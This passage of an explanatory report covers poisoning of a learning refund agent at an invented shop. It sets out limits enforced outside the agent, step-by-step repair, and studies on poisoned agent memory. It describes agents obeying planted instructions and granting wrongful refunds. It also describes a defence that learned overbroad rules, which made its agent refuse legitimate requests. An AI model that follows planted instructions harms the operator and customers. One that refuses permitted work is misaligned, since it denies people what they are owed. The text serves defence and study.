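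DriftGuard's main weakness against gradual poisoning is that it learns from changing one record at a time. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this misses interactions among records. Suppose three of the five refund examples that the agent retrieves are planted. Neutralising one still leaves two, and the agent may grant the refund anyway, so none of the three appears to have caused the decision. The shop could run its own replay after removing all the records from one account, or all those added in the past month. This wouldn't detect leniency already absorbed into the agent's rules or weights, but the weekly count and the fixed test set measure the agent's decisions whatever the source of the change.

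## Limiting the damage and repairing a poisoned agent

At the invented shop, the best weekly test raises an alarm only after about 15 extra refunds, and faster drift would cost more. The loss before the alarm depends on how much the agent can pay out without approval. The shop therefore needs limits that hold even if the agent has learned to grant every request.

### Limits that learning can't change

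These limits have to be enforced outside the agent's records, rules and weights. If "never refund more than $100" is a line in the agent's instructions, the learning loop can rewrite it, or retrieved examples can outweigh it. The same limit enforced by the payment system's code holds whatever the agent has learned.

Commercial tools can enforce such limits. AWS sells a gateway that checks each action an agent sends through it against fixed rules, outside the agent's own code. A code sample in AWS's *policy integration* caps the amount a refund tool can issue, so the gateway should deny a refund of 750. By default, the gateway blocks any action the operator has not allowed. HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026), a repost of an AWS announcement, describes newer rules that cover a series of actions, which a cap per customer requires. These are the vendor's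 descriptions, not test results. The gateway checks only the actions sent through it, so an old admin tool that can also issue refunds would bypass it.

Suppose the shop's agent has drifted so far that it grants all 100 out-of-policy requests a week, at a cost of $8,000. Order data is enough to refuse 70 of them, because it shows that the return period has ended or the parcel never came back. The other 30 are false claims that order data can't disprove, such as a claim that a coat arrived damaged. Of these, 24 are for $50 and 6 are for $200. The table adds one limit at a time. It assumes that staff refuse all the $200 claims and that 8 of the $50 claims come from customers who have already had such a refund that month.

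| Limit added | Wrongful refunds left | Weekly loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $8,000 |
| Eligibility check against order data | 30 | $2,400 |
| Staff approval above $100 | 24 | $1,200 |
| One discretionary refund per customer a month | 16 | $800 |

An attacker who knows the limits will aim for the small discretionary refunds that remain. Someone with ten accounts can claim $50 on each, unless the shop recognises that the accounts belong together. The agent might also split a $200 refund into four payments, so the approval limit has to apply to the total for each order. That total should include vouchers and free replacements, since they also cost the shop money.

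A weekly cap on total discretionary refunds would firmly limit the loss each week. However, honest claims would also count towards the cap, and a fraudster could use it up early in the week. Once the cap is reached, the shop should send further claims to staff instead of refusing them.

In *When AI Agents Take Actions*, a trade-press article on customer service, Willing (2026) recommends that the agent prepare expensive transactions and a person approve them. Willing also warns that such controls slow service for honest customers. Approval is only useful if staff see the order and the evidence, because a person who reads only the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake.

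### Making the agent consult the order data

When the code can't decide a case, the shop can at least require the agent to look up the order before it answers. A student project at Stanford offers modest evidence that this helps. The students trained a model to plant false facts, such as a wrong rent amount, in the memory of a simulated finance assistant. In 600 trials, the assistant retrieved the planted entry 96.5% of the time but repeated the false value only 53 times (8.83%).

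In a separate baseline with hand-written entries, the assistant used the false value in 5 of 18 answers when tools were optional and in 1 of 18 when it had to use them. That difference could easily be chance, and the project tested only one small model as the assistant. A false rent figure also conflicts directly with the account data, whereas a past refund for a late coat doesn't conflict with anything in the next customer's order. The agent needs the written policy as well to notice the problem with the refund.

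### Repair, step by step

Once the shop has good reason to think planted successes have changed its agent, the order of its response matters. The damage can spread if the agent keeps learning, and deleting records too quickly can destroy the evidence.

1. **Stop new learning.** The shop pauses storage, rule-writing and retraining. The agent can keep serving customers within the fixed limits, with staff taking the doubtful cases.
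2. **Keep the evidence.** Staff copy the records, rules, model and logs before changing any of them. They move suspect records into quarantine, where investigators can read them but the agent can't retrieve them. Willing notes that logs often show only that the "System" executed a command. The shop's logs should also show which rules and examples the agent used for each decision.
3. **Return to a dated version.** The version has to predate the poisoning, which may have begun long before the alarm. If the shop has saved 26 weekly versions, it can run the fixed test set on the middle one, discard half the range and repeat. About five tests find the last good version, provided the fault stayed once it appeared. Staff then reapply any genuine policy changes made since that date.
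4. **Trace the cause.** Starting from the known planted records, staff find every rule, stored case and model that drew on them. They also look for other records from the same accounts.
5. **Remove the planted records and everything derived from them.** A bad item can stay only if it has been corrected and checked.
6. **Rerun the fixed test set.** Staff add the cases that exposed the problem, along with valid claims that resemble them.
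7. **Resume in stages.** The shop first closes the route by which the records got in. It can then turn retrieval back on, followed by new rules under review and finally retraining, which is the hardest to undo.

If a repair fails its tests, the shop should stay on the old version. In *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a study of updates to personal assistants, none of 20 attempted template repairs passed verification. Two of them fixed the confirmed faults but made the assistant less useful.

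### Why deleting the planted records isn't enough

Suppose 20 planted records about late coats lead the shop's system to write one rule. The agent decides 300 cases under that rule, and the shop saves 200 of them as new successes. Staff then find and delete the 20 planted records, but the rule still applies and the 200 cases are still saved. If the shop has also saved 40 independent, correct decisions on similar requests, the deletion lowers the tainted share only from 220 of 260 (85%) to 200 of 240 (83%). Deleting the rule as well wouldn't be enough, because the system could write it again from the 200 cases.

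Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, define what a repair has to cover as

C(F) = Reach(F)

where F is the set of items known to be bad and Reach(F) is F together with everything that the system derived from it, directly or through other items. Here F contains 20 records, and C(F) contains at least 221 items: the 20 records, the rule and the 200 stored cases. It also includes any second rule based on those cases and any model trained on them.

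MEMOREPAIR first takes all of C(F) out of service. It then rebuilds what it can from sound material and returns each item to use only after it passes a check. In tests involving events such as the deletion or correction of a source, six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in use. MEMOREPAIR left none, but that follows from its design if the record of what came from what is complete.

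Rebuilding was much less successful. On one set of tool-use tasks, the method restored 22.4% of the items it treated as potentially repairable after a deletion, and 45.1% after a correction. The shop may therefore gain more by correcting cases than by only deleting them. If the policy check finds that 60 of the 200 stored refunds were due anyway, those can go back into the agent's memory. For each of the other 140, staff can keep the original in quarantine and write a new example with the right decision, clearly marked as written by staff.

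Deleting the planted record works when the system hasn't derived anything from it. In a test in *MemPoison*, deleting the record and running retrieval again restored clean answers in more than 90% of poisoned cases. Deletion had little effect in *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent that turns past tasks into skills. In 10 of 25 tasks, the agent selected a skill that automated checks classed as a violation, and it still did so in 8 after the source records were deleted. This was a small test on one model, and the agent didn't carry out the harmful actions.

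Searching the rules for suspicious wording is a poor way to trace the damage. In the same study, a language model flagged 98.5% of the poisoned source records but only 11.4% of the skills that one of the two systems had written from them. The shop should find the bad records first, then follow the links from them to the rules.

A deleted item can also come back. In *Safe Personal RSI*, researchers deleted an itinerary from an assistant's memory and confirmed that it was gone. After the assistant had been idle for 11 minutes, an entry reappeared because the conversation it came from was still available. Deleting a stored case at the shop would achieve little if the system could recreate it from the chat log. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) therefore recommends judging a deletion by the agent's later behaviour as well as by whether the record is gone.

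### When the links are incomplete

Tracing depends on provenance that many systems don't keep. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that a system that condenses its records into summaries may destroy the links a repair would follow. In that case, the shop can remove everything the system derived after the earliest planted record and rebuild from cases that pass the policy check. This discards some good lessons, but no one has to guess which lessons were affected.

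Filters cannot replace the missing links. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, planted 30 bad entries and scored repairs from 0 to 1 on how much poison they removed, how much useful memory they kept and whether the poison returned. Detectors that look for suspicious content scored 0.036. When an entry mixed a bad instruction with a genuine fact, none of the automatic methods could remove the instruction and keep the fact, so a person had to handle those entries.

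Even with good links, an agent that gives the right answer after a repair may go wrong again. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested repairs on 150 simulated cases in shopping, travel and customer support where a known faulty memory had already led the agent to a wrong answer. They checked whether the repaired agent answered correctly, then asked the last question again with the repaired memory. The final column below is the product of the two results.

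| Repair | Correct after repair | Of those, wrong when asked again | Correct both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% |
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% |
| Trace the effects and redo the relevant steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% |
| Let a language model choose what to redo | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% |
| Trace the effects and redo nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% |

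Wang and colleagues favour the third method because it has the highest immediate success rate and needs only 5.7 model calls per case, compared with 24 for the last method. For a shop that repairs its agent once after an attack, the extra calls matter little, and the last method is the better choice.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about removing derived records. The tracing method classified 141 of 143 derived memories as independently supported and quarantined none. It counts a memory as supported if it has one unaffected source, even if that source backs only part of the content. By that standard, the record of a wrongful refund based on a planted rule could stay in memory because it also cites a genuine order number. The shop should check whether the order data justifies the refund without the rule.

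Repairing the agent's memory does not recover refunds already paid. If 210 of the 300 refunds were wrongful, the shop has lost $16,800. The eligibility check would have prevented that loss, because a late return shows up in the order data.

### How often repair is incomplete

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It ran each of 310 cases from office work, daily life, and code and science on 24 configurations, which combined two agent frameworks, four memory systems and three language models. In each case, the agent met malicious content during an ordinary task and could save it. If it did, the researchers made two copies of the poisoned memory. With one, they tested whether the content caused harm in a later task. With the other, they tested whether the agent could clean its memory when given a general request that didn't identify the bad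 entry.

The malicious content persisted in 84.2% of cases, and the whole attack succeeded in 50.3%. Among the poisoned cases, the agent removed or neutralised the bad content in 86.3%, kept all the good memories it was supposed to keep in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. The most common failure was therefore dealing with the bad content but losing at least one good memory. An operator who checked only whether the bad entry was gone would have counted those repairs as successes.

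Results depended heavily on the combination of memory system, model and framework. With the memory system A-MEM and the model GPT-5.5, full repair succeeded in 93% of poisoned cases on the OpenClaw framework and 24% on Hermes. Chen and colleagues ran each combination once per case and used a language model to judge most outcomes. That judge agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time. These limits can't plausibly explain a 69-point gap. The shop can't rely on a repair rate measured on someone else's agent, so it should practice repair on a copy of its own system by planting harmless records and trying to remove them.

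These attacks planted instructions and false rules, not successes, and the agent had to do the cleaning itself. Staff with a list of the planted records should find them more reliably than the agent did. They could still delete good records too, for example by removing every late-return case when only some were planted.

### When a defence learns to refuse

If a shop that has just lost money lets its agent learn from the attack, the agent may start refusing legitimate requests. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) studied SED, a defence that looks for harmful episodes in an agent's work and writes security rules from them. In a simulated Slack workspace, they hid an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly flagged the episode as harmful. But the rule it wrote was too broad, and the agent began to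 refuse people who were allowed to add or invite members.

The agent completed all 50 legitimate requests of this kind over ten runs without the poisoned episode. After a single poisoned episode, it completed 18 of 50 and wrongly refused at least one request in every run. Its performance on unrelated tasks didn't change. The original attack failed in all 60 further attempts, so a test that measured only security would have missed the wrongful refusals.

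Ordinary use only partly reversed the effect, with success recovering to between 60% and 65%. Noor and Jiang then tried two remedies. The first showed the rule-writing model a similar but legitimate request alongside the attack. The second generated eight legitimate requests for each new rule and narrowed the rule if it would block them or lacked an exception for authorised users. In a separate batch of runs, the share of legitimate requests completed rose from 52% to 82% with the first remedy and 88% with the second. With another model, gpt-oss-120b, the first remedy did better, raising the share from 44% to 72%, compared with 60% for the second. Some refusals continued even when the rule contained the right exception, because the agent applied it too cautiously.

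The attack works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction. Three newer models ignored it, so SED had nothing to learn from. But SED also wrote needlessly strict rules without an attacker, when its judge mistook legitimate actions for harmful ones.

After the late-coat attack, for instance, the shop might overcorrect by refusing all coats returned more than 30 days after the order. If the return period starts on delivery, this would turn away customers whose coats arrived two weeks late. If the agent wrongly refuses 5% of the 900 valid requests each week, 45 customers miss out on a total of $3,600 that the shop owes them. These refusals also lower the refund total, so the repair looks like a success.

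The shop therefore has to measure the share of valid requests the agent refuses, as well as the share of invalid ones it grants. Running the policy check on every refusal will find many of the wrongful ones. For claims that the order data can't settle, staff can review a sample of refusals, and customers need an easy way to ask for a person.

### How much learning to allow

After the repair, the shop could leave learning off, let the agent learn only from cases that staff have approved, or let it learn freely within the fixed limits. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP04 Maintain feedback control loops for continuous improvement* claims that agents which keep improving outperform those frozen at release, but gives no figures. No published study appears to compare the three choices for a refund agent. The closest evidence is from Xiong and colleagues' medical agent, which did best when it stored only verified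 results. It did worse when it stored everything than when it stored nothing new.

At the invented shop, the limits greatly reduce what the agent can gain by learning to decide refunds. With all the limits in place, an agent that grants every request loses the shop $800 a week, compared with about $40 at the original error rate of 5%. Learning to avoid every error could save about $2,080 a year in wrongful refunds, but less than three weeks of granting every request would cancel that saving.

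| Choice | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learning off | Staff write every change themselves | The agent falls behind new products and kinds of request |
| Staff-approved cases only | 20 minutes a week for ten cases, at two minutes each | Staff approve a misleading case or rule |
| Free learning within limits | No approval time, but closer monitoring and occasional repairs | Overpayments of up to $800 a week, and wrongful refusals that the limits don't prevent |

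Letting the agent learn freely is hard to justify for refund decisions, because the limits cap only overpayment and wouldn't stop it from learning to refuse honest customers. Learning from approved cases has little downside and lets staff choose examples of both correct refusals and refunds. The agent could still learn freely how to phrase its replies, as long as a separate check controls payments.

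A shop with a few disputed refunds a week might reasonably leave learning off and have staff decide them. A business that handles hundreds of damage claims has more to gain from a learning agent, but also more money at risk under the same limits. It should set those limits by how much it could afford to lose during the weeks that a change in the agent's behavior might go unnoticed.
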